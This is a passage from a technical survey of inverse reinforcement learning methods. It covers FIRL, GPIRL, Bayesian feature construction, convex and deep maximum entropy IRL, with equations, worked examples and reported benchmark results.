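| Red striped state elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

(Adding a constant to all the rewards would make no difference, so the table sets the plain exit to 0.)

In the first round, no constraint affects the fifth state, so the program gives it the average reward of the group. The tree tests for red and then for stripes, which puts both red striped states in one leaf. In the second round, those two states can have the same reward without any departure, and the program raises the fifth state from 0.25 to 1. The values are still not unique. For example, the program would accept any reward of 0 or less for the red exit.

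This generalisation depends on keeping the tree small. Suppose a third component feature, "in the north of the map", is true only of the fifth state. A larger tree could use it to separate the rewards of 1 and 0.25 and fit the first table exactly. The next quadratic program would then reach zero departure, and the loop would end with the fifth state's reward still at 0.25.

When the tree is small, FIRL is less likely to stall than Modular IRL because the first table already has to satisfy the full margin.

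The final tree has three leaves, although one rule describes the reward. "Not red" and "red and not striped" have the same reward, but the tree can't combine them because they lie on different branches. The number of these duplicate leaves grows as features are added.

### Lawful and outlaw drivers

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts who like to drive fast. The lawful driver doesn't speed in the right lane, and the outlaw slows down near police cars. Each rule depends on speed combined with either lane or police presence, so a weighted sum of the separate features can't express it properly.

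A supplement to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method, with maximum margin planning (MMP), and with MMPBoost, which adds classifiers to a linear cost as new features. MMPBoost used trees of depth 5 and ran for 8 iterations. In the next table, "wrong actions" is the percentage of cases where the learner mispredicts the expert's action, and "distance" is the gap between their feature expectations.

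| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Distance | Speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
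| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

MMPBoost does no better than plain MMP, and both soon slow to the lowest speed, 1. Levine and colleagues attribute MMPBoost's result to its lack of feature selection. Its classification trees choose which features to test, but its initial linear fit uses all of them, and the many irrelevant ones prevent it from finding a reasonable reward.

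MMPBoost was also started with only one feature, so that its classifiers could select the others over 16 iterations. Version S started with the indicator for speed 1, which was known to be relevant, and version L started with the indicator for the middle lane. When trained on the lawful driver, version S matches that driver's average speed exactly but sometimes speeds in the right lane. When trained on the outlaw, it often speeds near police cars. Average speed is therefore a poor measure of whether a learner has found the rule.

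FIRL mispredicts nearly a quarter of the expert's actions, only about one percentage point fewer than version S in either test. Its advantage is clearer in the distance, which is about a third of version S's. This may be because several actions are often almost equally good, so a learner can choose differently from the expert and still drive similarly.

Levine and colleagues also attribute FIRL's lead to its optimisation, which takes the whole state space into account instead of only two paths. FIRL's developers ran the comparison in an environment they chose, and they didn't include LEARCH.

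### Imperfect experts and large state spaces

FIRL's constraints treat every demonstrated action as optimal. In the earlier two-exit example, the expert took A in 8 of 10 demonstrations and B in the other 2. The program would require A and B each to be better than the other by ε, so it would have no solution. The Boltzmann likelihood fits the same data with a reward difference of 0.77.

A mistake can also distort the learned reward without causing a contradiction. If the expert visits a state once and takes a wrong turn there, the program must find a reward that makes that turn optimal. The tree may then add a leaf to fit this reward, with a conjunction that doesn't describe anything the expert cares about.

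The size of the program is another limit. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, counts |S| × |A| optimality constraints, one for each state-action pair. A 32×32 grid with five actions has 5,120 constraints, which a modern solver can handle easily. A 1,000×1,000 map with the same actions has 5 million constraints on a million unknown rewards, and FIRL has to solve the program again in every round, while LEARCH only has to run a path planner on the map.

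### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) kept the conjunctions but dropped the quadratic program and the tree. Its reward is a weighted sum of conjunctions, and a state can satisfy several at once. A Boltzmann likelihood connects the reward to the demonstrations, so an occasional mistake in them lowers the probability of a reward without ruling it out.

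Nobody knows in advance how many conjunctions the reward needs. With M component features there are up to 3ᴹ possible conjunctions, since each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent. Choi and Kim assign probabilities to sets of conjunctions with the Indian buffet process, which builds a set one component feature at a time. The first feature is added to a random number of conjunctions, with mean α. The m-th feature is added to each existing conjunction with probability k/m, where k is the number of earlier features in it, and starts an average of α/m new ones. A smaller α therefore favours fewer conjunctions. A separate part of the prior favours using few component features overall.

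The algorithm searches by random sampling. It repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding a feature to a conjunction, negating it or adjusting a weight, and accepts or rejects the change based on how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations and fits the prior. Features and weights change together, so there is no separate reward table for a regressor to fit.

The cost is a large number of forward solves, because a change to the reward changes the optimal values. With 128 component features and 4 conjunctions, one pass through all the variables involves up to about 1,300 proposals. (This count follows from the algorithm's loops and isn't a figure that Choi and Kim report.)

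They compared the method with FIRL on a 32×32 grid of coloured objects. The component features state whether the nearest object of a given colour is within a given distance. The true reward is 1 if the agent is within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 of colour 2, −2 if it meets only the condition on colour 1, and 0 otherwise. FIRL produced 21 features and the Bayesian method produced these 4, where dᵢ is the distance to the nearest object of colour i:

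| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | d₁ < 3 and d₂ < 2 |
| −11.53 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 |
| −7.29 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 and d₃ < 9 |
| 0.51 | not d₃ < 9 |

The first two conjunctions are exactly the conditions in the true reward. The others involve colour 3, which is irrelevant, and one of them has a large weight. Where the true reward is −2, the learned reward is −18.8 near colour 3 and −11.0 far from it. The features are easy to read, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that colour 3 matters.

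The Bayesian method also led to better behaviour than FIRL. Choi and Kim mainly credit its ability to use several conjunctions per state, whereas FIRL's tree assigns each state to a single leaf. When the expert took a random action 20% of the time, the Bayesian method outperformed both FIRL and GPIRL, the Gaussian process method. Choi and Kim suggest its likelihood is particularly robust to noise.

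FIRL did badly in Choi and Kim's highway test, where the expert, much like the outlaw driver, avoids high speeds near police cars. It failed to find good features, and its reward was very different from the true one. Changes of lane or speed failed 30% of the time in this test, which may have contributed, because FIRL's constraints offer weaker guarantees when actions have uncertain outcomes. Choi and Kim didn't test this explanation.

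They also applied their method to 500 trips by San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. It predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, against 85.0% for a Bayesian method with a linear reward on the component features and 77.1% for the shortest path. The share of route distance on the correct roads was 48.7%, 46.9% and 32.9%, respectively. The comparison with the linear method is the most useful because both methods use the same kind of likelihood, and it suggests that conjunctions add only one or two percentage points here.

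One learned conjunction strongly penalises turns on a highway, except the soft right turns that lead to exit ramps. The heaviest penalty, however, is for hard left turns, which were already a component feature, so a linear reward can express it without a learned conjunction. Choi and Kim left FIRL out of this test because it wasn't straightforward to adapt to trips with different destinations.

### Choosing polynomial features

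Yes-or-no features suit discrete properties, such as lanes and colours, better than continuous ones, such as angles and speeds. For continuous states, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki start with polynomials of the state variables, such as x, x² and xy, and select some of them as features of a linear reward. Polynomials can also express conjunctions, because the product of two yes-or-no features is 1 only when both are 1.

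They argue that polynomials are useful because they let the learner match the statistical moments of the expert's states. Matching the averages of x and x², for example, also matches the variance of x. The square matters for a task such as holding a pendulum still, because a reward that is linear in velocity can favour spinning in one direction but can't peak at zero velocity.

Six state variables give 27 candidate polynomial features of degree 1 or 2, and 83 with degree 3 included. Baimukashev and colleagues select among them by measuring how each feature's total along a trajectory correlates with the trajectory's probability. This makes sense under the maximum entropy model, in which trajectories with more reward are more probable, so features that affect the reward should rise or fall with probability. But a feature that doesn't affect the reward could also correlate with probability if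 it tends to occur together with one that does.

They tested the method on three standard control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-link arm. They compared it with using the raw state variables, all the candidates, a random selection and features that people had chosen by trial and error. They report that the learned rewards capture the expert's behaviour. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also aims for a compact, readable reward, in systems with many state variables.

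Unlike FIRL, these methods select features without alternating between a reward table and a regression tree. This saves computation, but if the candidates don't include the right term, there is no table to show where the reward fits badly.

### A convex reward step in 2025

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to the other half of FIRL, the optimisation over reward tables, and revive a formulation by Ng and Russell. They argue that most IRL methods search for a local optimum and may need many iterations, which is a problem in fields such as neuroscience, where later experiments depend on reproducible results.

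With the matrices from Ng and Russell's optimality condition, where P₁ describes the expert's actions and Pₐ an alternative, the problem is to

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and a limit on the size of each reward. The first sum measures how much better the expert's action is than the best alternative in each state. The second favours tables with few nonzero rewards. As with the penalty in maximum margin planning, the limit on rewards prevents the learner from gaining margin just by scaling up R.

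FIRL finds the table closest to what the current features can express, whereas optimizing this objective favors large margins and few rewards, regardless of the features. Zhu and colleagues show how to write the objective as a linear program with a penalty on the size of the rewards, which has 2|S||A| inequalities and takes a few lines of code with a standard solver. They also give a rule for choosing λ. Above a critical value, the best solution is zero reward everywhere, so the user can find the simplest nonzero reward by searching just below that value.

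On a 16×16 grid, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. Its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state but allow other actions to be equally good, so the disagreements probably come from ties. FIRL's margin ε prevents such ties in visited states.

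Zhu and colleagues also address experts who pursue one subgoal after another, so that their actions conflict. A single reward for the whole recording is then likely to be zero everywhere. They therefore divide the recording into segments and find a separate reward for each, requiring the expert to be optimal only among the states visited in that segment. In their example, a snake chases a reward that jumps to a new cell whenever the snake reaches it, and the learner is given the times of the jumps. This solves the problem of changing goals, but the method still treats a random mistake within a segment as optimal.

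The output is a reward table, and no fitting step extends it to new states. FIRL's penalty on squared departure from the current features is convex, so adding it to the objective would keep the problem convex and let a regression tree supply the features for the next round. Zhu and colleagues don't try this combination.

Linear constraints also make it easy to add other kinds of evidence. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* uses linear programming to describe the set of rewards consistent with recorded data, then picks one that separates the expert from a poor policy, such as a random one. If people have also compared pairs of behaviours, each comparison becomes another linear constraint on the reward.

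## GPIRL: learning the rewards and the Gaussian process together

Modular IRL, LEARCH and FIRL all alternate between changing rewards and fitting a function to the changes. A year after FIRL, its developers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, published GPIRL in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). GPIRL avoids the alternation by maximising a single objective over the rewards and the Gaussian process. Vroman later used it as a baseline.

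### Rewards at a few points and everywhere else

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by the kernel. A Gaussian process can therefore predict the reward of a new state from known rewards and also give a variance for each prediction.

GPIRL begins with a set of feature points, each a list of feature values. The unknown rewards at these points form a vector u. Let K(u,u) be the matrix of kernel values between the feature points, and K(r,u) the matrix of kernel values between every state and every feature point. The reward table is then the mean prediction given u:

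r = K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u.

The same formula gives rewards in a new environment, as long as its states have the same features.

The exact model would average over all reward tables consistent with u, but that integral has no closed form. Levine and colleagues therefore set the variance of the predictions to zero and keep only the mean.

They use the kernel

k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where b is the variance of the rewards and λⱼ is the relevance weight of feature j. GPIRL learns b and the weights together with u.

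### One objective

GPIRL maximises the sum of two log-probabilities:

log P(D | r) + log P(u, b, λ).

The first is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. This model uses a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, but defines the value of a state as V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) instead of Vroman's average. Fixing β doesn't limit the model, because scaling up the rewards also makes the policy choose the highest-valued actions more often.

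The second is the Gaussian process likelihood. Apart from a constant, and with K short for K(u,u), it is

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(b, λ).

The term −½ uᵀK⁻¹u is very negative if points that the kernel treats as similar have different rewards. The term −½ log|K| penalises flexible kernels, since the determinant is largest when the rewards at different points can vary independently. The last term is a prior on the kernel's settings.

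The learner can therefore give two similar states different rewards only if this makes the expert's choices sufficiently more probable. A standard gradient-based optimiser (L-BFGS) adjusts u, b and all the weights together. Its gradient passes through the Gaussian process, so the learner never produces a reward table that the function can't represent.

### How relevance weights select features

Suppose the features are the distances to the nearest red object and the nearest blue object. State A has distances (1, 1), B has (1, 5) and C has (3, 1). With b = 1, the kernel gives these covariances:

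| Weights (red, blue) | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

If A is the only feature point and its reward is 1, these numbers are also the predicted rewards of B and C. With equal weights, B gets almost no reward because its blue distance differs greatly from A's. With a low weight on blue, B gets nearly the same reward as A.

The Gaussian process likelihood determines which weights are better. Take two feature points with variance 1 and covariance ρ. Without the prior and the constant, the likelihood is as follows. (Both tables are calculations for illustration.)

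| Rewards at the two points | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.00 | −9.17 |

Lowering the weight on blue raises ρ for two states that differ only in blue distance. This improves the objective if the states have the same reward and worsens it if their rewards are opposite. Levine and colleagues also subtract Σⱼ log(λⱼ + 1), which pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

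FIRL selects features through the tests it includes in a tree, whereas GPIRL adjusts continuous weights by following a gradient. But each weight applies everywhere in feature space, so a feature that matters only near police cars, for instance, needs a substantial weight even where there are no police cars.

### When two points become indistinguishable

The objective has a flaw that ordinary Gaussian process regression avoids. With rewards of 1 at both points, the likelihood in the last table rises from 0.30 at ρ = 0.9 to 1.46 at ρ = 0.99 and 3.76 at ρ = 0.9999. It has no upper limit, because the determinant of K approaches zero as the two points become indistinguishable.

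In regression, the data prevent this. If the observed outputs are 1 and 0.9, the term −½ uᵀK⁻¹u falls without limit as ρ approaches 1, and it falls faster than the determinant term rises. Regression also usually adds noise to the diagonal of K, which keeps the determinant above zero. But in GPIRL the outputs are unknowns, so the optimiser can make them equal.

In the extreme case, it could set every reward to zero. With 16 demonstrations of 8 steps and five actions per state, each recorded action would then have probability 1/5, and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations would be −206. That is a poor fit, but the unbounded gain from the determinant approaching zero would outweigh the finite loss in log-likelihood.

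The problem also arises when feature selection works. If GPIRL correctly reduces the weight on blue to zero, two feature points that differ only in blue distance become identical, and the objective becomes infinite. Levine and colleagues explain that one of the two points is then redundant.

Their remedy is to treat the positions of the feature points as uncertain. If each feature value has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two points grows by 2σ² per feature. For two different feature points, the kernel becomes

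k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² − σ² Σⱼ λⱼ).

The extra term doesn't apply to a point's covariance with itself, so two distinct points can't be perfectly correlated if any feature has a positive weight. Levine and colleagues set 2σ² to 0.01. With b = 1 and weights of 1 on red and 0 on blue, two points at the same red distance then have a covariance of 0.995, and the determinant term can't exceed 2.3.

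Input noise is not enough if all the weights shrink to zero together, because the extra term then disappears. The determinant also approaches zero if b does. The prior therefore includes −½ tr(K⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. For two points with b = 1, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the determinant term by 1.1 but lowers this part of the prior by about 4,950. A larger b reduces the penalty, so the prior also discourages kernels under which every reward is likely to be close to zero.

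### Choosing the feature points

If every state supplies a feature point, the learner has to invert a matrix with |S| rows in every iteration. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, and that cube is about 1.07 billion for a 32×32 grid, compared with 2.1 million for 128 feature points.

Levine and colleagues use the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations as the points, then add random states until they reach a chosen number. The points have to cover the feature space well enough to represent a reward that the learner hasn't found yet. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points in principle, but nobody knows in advance where to put them.

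Using fewer points doesn't make the forward solves faster, because each evaluation of the objective requires the policy for the current rewards over the whole state space. The objective also has several local maxima, so the optimiser may have to restart from random settings, which multiplies the number of solves. A bad local maximum is one possible reason GPIRL failed in Vroman's XOR environment.

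### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues introduced the Objectworld benchmark to test GPIRL. Choi and Kim later tested on the same kind of 32×32 grid, with the same conditions for positive and negative rewards. In the original version, each object has an inner and an outer colour, and only outer colours 1 and 2 affect the reward. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions go in a random direction instead.

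The main baselines were maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, the same method with a prior that favours few features, and FIRL. Levine and colleagues also tried LEARCH, MMPBoost and three other margin-based or feature-matching methods, which consistently did worse than the main baselines. The score was the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. They measured it on the training map and on four new maps, and repeated each test eight times.

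With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true reward. It still did so with up to 12 colours, which means 768 features in the yes-or-no version. The linear methods couldn't represent the reward, and FIRL learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

The comparison with FIRL partly tests the two methods' models of the expert. The demonstrations came from the maximum entropy policy that GPIRL assumes, while FIRL requires every recorded action to be optimal.

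Continuous distances required a different kernel, because the true reward jumps at a distance of 3 cells from colour 1 and is constant further away. A kernel that treats all distances alike has difficulty representing both the jump and the flat region. Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through an S-shaped curve with a learned centre and width. With a centre of 3 and a width parameter of 0.5, for example, distances of 2 and 4 become 0.12 and 0.88, while 8 and 10 become practically the same. If the curve gets too steep before its centre is right, the gradient for the centre vanishes and the search gets stuck, which is where the random restarts mattered most.

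### Speeding near police

The highway test had three lanes, and the agent could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The expert resembled the outlaw driver in FIRL's test. It drove as fast as possible, but stayed at or below twice the speed of traffic when it was within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highway but much better on new highways. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the training highway but had not expressed them in terms of speed and police. GPIRL got similar results from human and synthetic demonstrations, which supports its model of mistakes better than the Objectworld results do.

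Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features for a linear reward are already available.

### Avoiding the forward solve

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) kept GPIRL's reward model but removed the forward solve, which is impractical for a robot arm or a car with continuous controls. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Computing this probability is difficult because it requires summing the exponential over all the alternative sequences.

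They approximate the total reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function of the actions. If g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the log-likelihood is approximately

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| + constant.

Suppose there is a single action and the reward has a peak of steepness h at a distance d from the expert's action. The expression becomes −½hd² + ½ log h. For a fixed h it is highest when d = 0, and for a fixed d it is highest when h = 1/d². Maximizing it therefore favors a reward with a peak near the expert's action, and the closer the peak is to that action, the steeper it should be.

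A demonstration only has to be better than small variations on itself. A driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a bad route is still a suitable expert. But when an expert's route is the best one, the method can't use that information. It also requires features with derivatives and environments without randomness.

On a simulated two-link arm, only the Gaussian process version could learn the reward from the position of the arm's tip. The linear version needed a grid of 25 hand-made features. Levine and Koltun also recorded sixteen 13-second examples of people driving in three styles. The next table compares the learned driving with human drives that the learner hadn't seen. "Behind" and "in front" are the times spent within two car-lengths of another car.

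| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Behind (s) | In front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned styles are easy to tell apart, but they match the human's driving less closely than one would expect from the first two speeds. The learned tailgater drives 18 km/h slower than the human and never gets in front of anyone.

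### Deep Gaussian processes

Jin and colleagues, who stack Gaussian processes so that the first layer transforms the features, also train both layers with a single objective. The exact likelihood is intractable, so they maximise a lower bound on it that accounts for uncertainty in the first layer. Feature points keep the computation manageable here too, since it grows with nK² instead of n³ for n states and K points.

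In the binary world benchmark, where changing the colour of one cell can reverse the reward, both GPIRL and the deep version performed satisfactorily on the training map, but the deep version was much better on new maps. In plots of the transformed features, states with the same reward form clusters, whereas in the original features they are mixed together with other states. This suggests that the deep version's advantage comes from the first layer.

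### Kernels in large populations

Kernel rewards don't have to be probabilistic. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) study very large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others, as drivers do in traffic. They represent the reward as a weighted sum of kernel functions and find it by gradient ascent on a likelihood. In a traffic game where preferences reverse between states, a linear reward with a similar number of parameters had more than ten times the kernel reward's error in recovering the policy.

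Anahtarci and colleagues prove that their likelihood is smooth enough for gradient ascent, but they assume exact knowledge of the population's distribution and the expert's expected features. They leave the analysis of finite samples to future work. Their method outputs a single reward, with no indication of its uncertainty.

### How certain is the recovered reward?

A Gaussian process can provide a variance for every prediction, but GPIRL discards it. Levine and colleagues suggested in 2011 that an agent could use the variance to avoid states whose rewards are uncertain, or to ask the expert for more demonstrations there. Jin and colleagues also use single estimates when they transfer a reward to a new map, because the full calculation takes too long.

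Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, do give a formula for the variance. They infer rewards at the observed states from the expert's preferences between actions, with a separate Gaussian process for each action. Because they compute returns under the observed policy instead of solving for a new one, the returns are linear in the rewards. For fixed kernel settings, finding the most probable rewards is then a convex problem. The variance of the reward at a new state x is

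k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ,

where kₓ lists the covariances between x and the observed states, and σ² is now the variance of noise in the rewards. Without noise, and with the lower weight on blue in the earlier example, observing A leaves a variance of 0.15 at B and 0.98 at C, compared with 1 before.

This formula measures only how far a state is from the observed ones. It treats the inferred rewards as if someone had measured them, although many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The true uncertainty can therefore be much larger than the formula gives, even at states the expert visited.

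Bayesian IRL addresses this by estimating the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the prior and the demonstrations. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, notes that random sampling is important for approximating the posterior in complex cases. However, sampling is slow in large problems. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) guides the search for good rewards with a Gaussian process over the reward function's parameters instead of over states.

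*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the Gaussian process to the optimal returns Q(s, a) instead of the rewards. The reward then follows without a forward solve:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

In QVIRL, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each return, along with learned features for the kernel. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution. Training balances the likelihood of the demonstrations against the distance between the resulting distribution of rewards and the prior.

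The paper tests these distributions on 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. The reference is ValueWalk, a slow sampling method. AVRIL is an earlier fast method that keeps only a single estimate of the returns. The next table shows the share of states whose true reward lies inside each method's 90% interval. It also shows the true return of two policies, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100. The first policy maximises the average return over the posterior, and the second, the cautious policy, maximises the average over the worst 10% of cases.

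| Method | True reward in 90% interval | Return of average policy | Return of cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow, while QVIRL's contain the true reward about as often as they should. Coverage alone is weak evidence of learning, since intervals that repeated an accurate prior would also contain 90% of the rewards, but QVIRL's returns show that it has learned more than the prior. The expert in these tests behaves exactly as the model assumes, so the intervals may be less reliable for human demonstrations.

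The cautious policy brought QVIRL little benefit. Its average return in the worst 10% of cases, measured with ValueWalk's posterior, was 49.7, compared with 49.0 for the average policy, a difference well within the margin of error.

Asking for more demonstrations worked better. When QVIRL's uncertainty determined where the expert should start next, the learner improved almost as fast on the grids as it did with ValueWalk, and in a lunar landing game it improved much faster than with random starting points. AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests.

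QVIRL learns only from the states in its training data, so it needs extra trajectories to give useful estimates of uncertainty away from the expert's path. Its reliance on returns may also make transfer harder, because returns depend on the transition probabilities. GPIRL's reward is a direct function of the features, so it applies to a new map without further calculation.

Expert demonstrations also leave the reward uncertain in bad states, because a good expert would never enter them. Lee, Choi and Oh reduce this uncertainty by training their Gaussian process on both expert demonstrations and demonstrations of what not to do, which provide evidence about low-reward regions.

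## Deep maximum entropy IRL: one network step per reward update

GPIRL learns nonlinear rewards without alternating, but each of its predictions uses every feature point, so an intricate reward needs more points and more computation. Wulfmeier and colleagues kept GPIRL's maximum entropy model of the expert but replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose size doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Their method again alternates reward updates with regression, but each regression step is a single small adjustment of the network's weights.

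### Expert visits minus expected visits

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum entropy model in 2008 and used it to describe how people drive. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's policy match the expert's feature totals. Many policies usually do, and the model picks the most random of them, because any other choice would add a preference that the data don't support. In an environment without randomness, a complete run of states then has probability

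P(run) = exp(Σₛ n(s) r(s)) / Z,

where n(s) is the number of times the run visits state s, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible runs. A run that earns 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

The gradient follows in two lines. The logarithm of P is Σₛ n(s) r(s) − log Z. Differentiating the first term with respect to r(s) gives the expert's visits to s, and differentiating log Z gives the average number of visits over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. Averaged over the demonstrations, this is

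g(s) = ∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − μ(s),

where μ_D(s) is the expert's average number of visits per demonstration and μ(s) is the number expected under the current reward. LEARCH's functional gradient has the same form, except that it counts visits on the single best path.

In the earlier two-exit example, 8 of 10 demonstrations take exit A. With all rewards at zero, g is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. If A leads to another state C before the run ends, g is also 0.3 for C, whereas Vroman's discounted gradient was larger for A than for C.

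When actions have random outcomes, the model becomes a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). The derivative of this V weights each action by its probability:

∂V(s)/∂r(j) = Σₐ π(s, a) ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j).

Vroman's average return has an extra factor in the same place, 1 + β(Q − V), which can be negative. Without that factor, ∂V(s)/∂r(j) is exactly the expected number of visits to j from s onwards. The derivative of log π(s, a) is ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j) − ∂V(s)/∂r(j), and when the learner adds these up along a demonstration, the terms for later states cancel on average. What remains is the expert's visits minus the expected visits from the start. (With discounting, the cancellation requires the likelihood to weight step t by γᵗ.)

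The expected visits take little computation. The learner puts a probability of 1 on the starting state, moves it forward according to the policy and the transition probabilities, and adds up the probability that reaches each state. On an 8×8 grid with four actions and 15 rounds, value iteration and this forward pass together take about 0.5 million multiplications, compared with 15.7 million for Vroman's full table of derivatives.

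For a linear reward, the likelihood is concave, so any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* proves that maximising the likelihood is the dual of the original problem of maximising entropy while matching the expert's features, and that the two problems have the same optimal value.

### Backpropagating the difference

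Each iteration of deep maximum entropy IRL has five steps:

1. Compute the reward of every state by passing its features through the network.
2. Solve the MDP for the Boltzmann policy.
3. Compute the expected visits μ(s) under that policy.
4. Subtract them from the expert's visits to get g.
5. Backpropagate g through the network and update the weights.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the rewards with respect to the weights, with one row per state. By the chain rule, the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. Backpropagation computes this product without building J. The signal at the network's output is g, the difference in visits, rather than the prediction error used in ordinary training. If the network is a single linear layer, Jᵀg is the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature totals, which recovers the linear method of 2008.

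Wulfmeier and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They applied the same network to every cell of a map and penalized large weights.

### A regression that stops after one step

This procedure looks unlike Modular IRL because no regression routine ever sees a list of labels. The two are closely related, though, as a short calculation shows (it isn't in either source). Let f(s) be the network's output for state s. Modular IRL would propose the labels r′ = r + αg and fit the network to them, for example by minimising the squared error

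E = ½ Σₛ (f(s) − r′(s))².

At the start of the fit f equals r, so the error in each state is −αg(s), and the gradient of E with respect to the weights is −αJᵀg. A single gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

Δθ = ηα Jᵀg.

This is the backpropagation update with a step size of ηα. Deep maximum entropy IRL is therefore Modular IRL with a different model of the expert and a regression that stops after one step. From the second step on, a regression trained to convergence continues to fit the old labels, while Wulfmeier's method solves the MDP again and computes a new g.

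Stopping after one step makes the update follow the gradient of the likelihood itself, so a small enough step raises the likelihood unless Jᵀg is zero. Modular IRL, by contrast, can lose the proposed change altogether if a cautious regressor treats it as noise. One step also generalises more freely. It changes the rewards by approximately ηα JJᵀg, and the matrix JJᵀ acts like a Gaussian process's kernel, spreading the change at one state to states that the network treats as similar. A full fit limits this spread because it uses the old reward as the label for any state with zero gradient.

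The main drawback is that the reward function must be differentiable, which rules out ordinary decision trees. The result of a single step also depends on the units of the features. The next table uses the earlier example of four states with two yes-or-no features, where the reward step proposes a change of 0.1 for the state with both features. Here α = 0.1, η = 0.25, and the reward is linear with a constant term.

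| Features | Proposed change | One step | One step, striped coded as 10 | Full fit, either coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Striped only | 0 | 0.050 | 2.525 | 0.025 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.075 | 2.550 | 0.075 |

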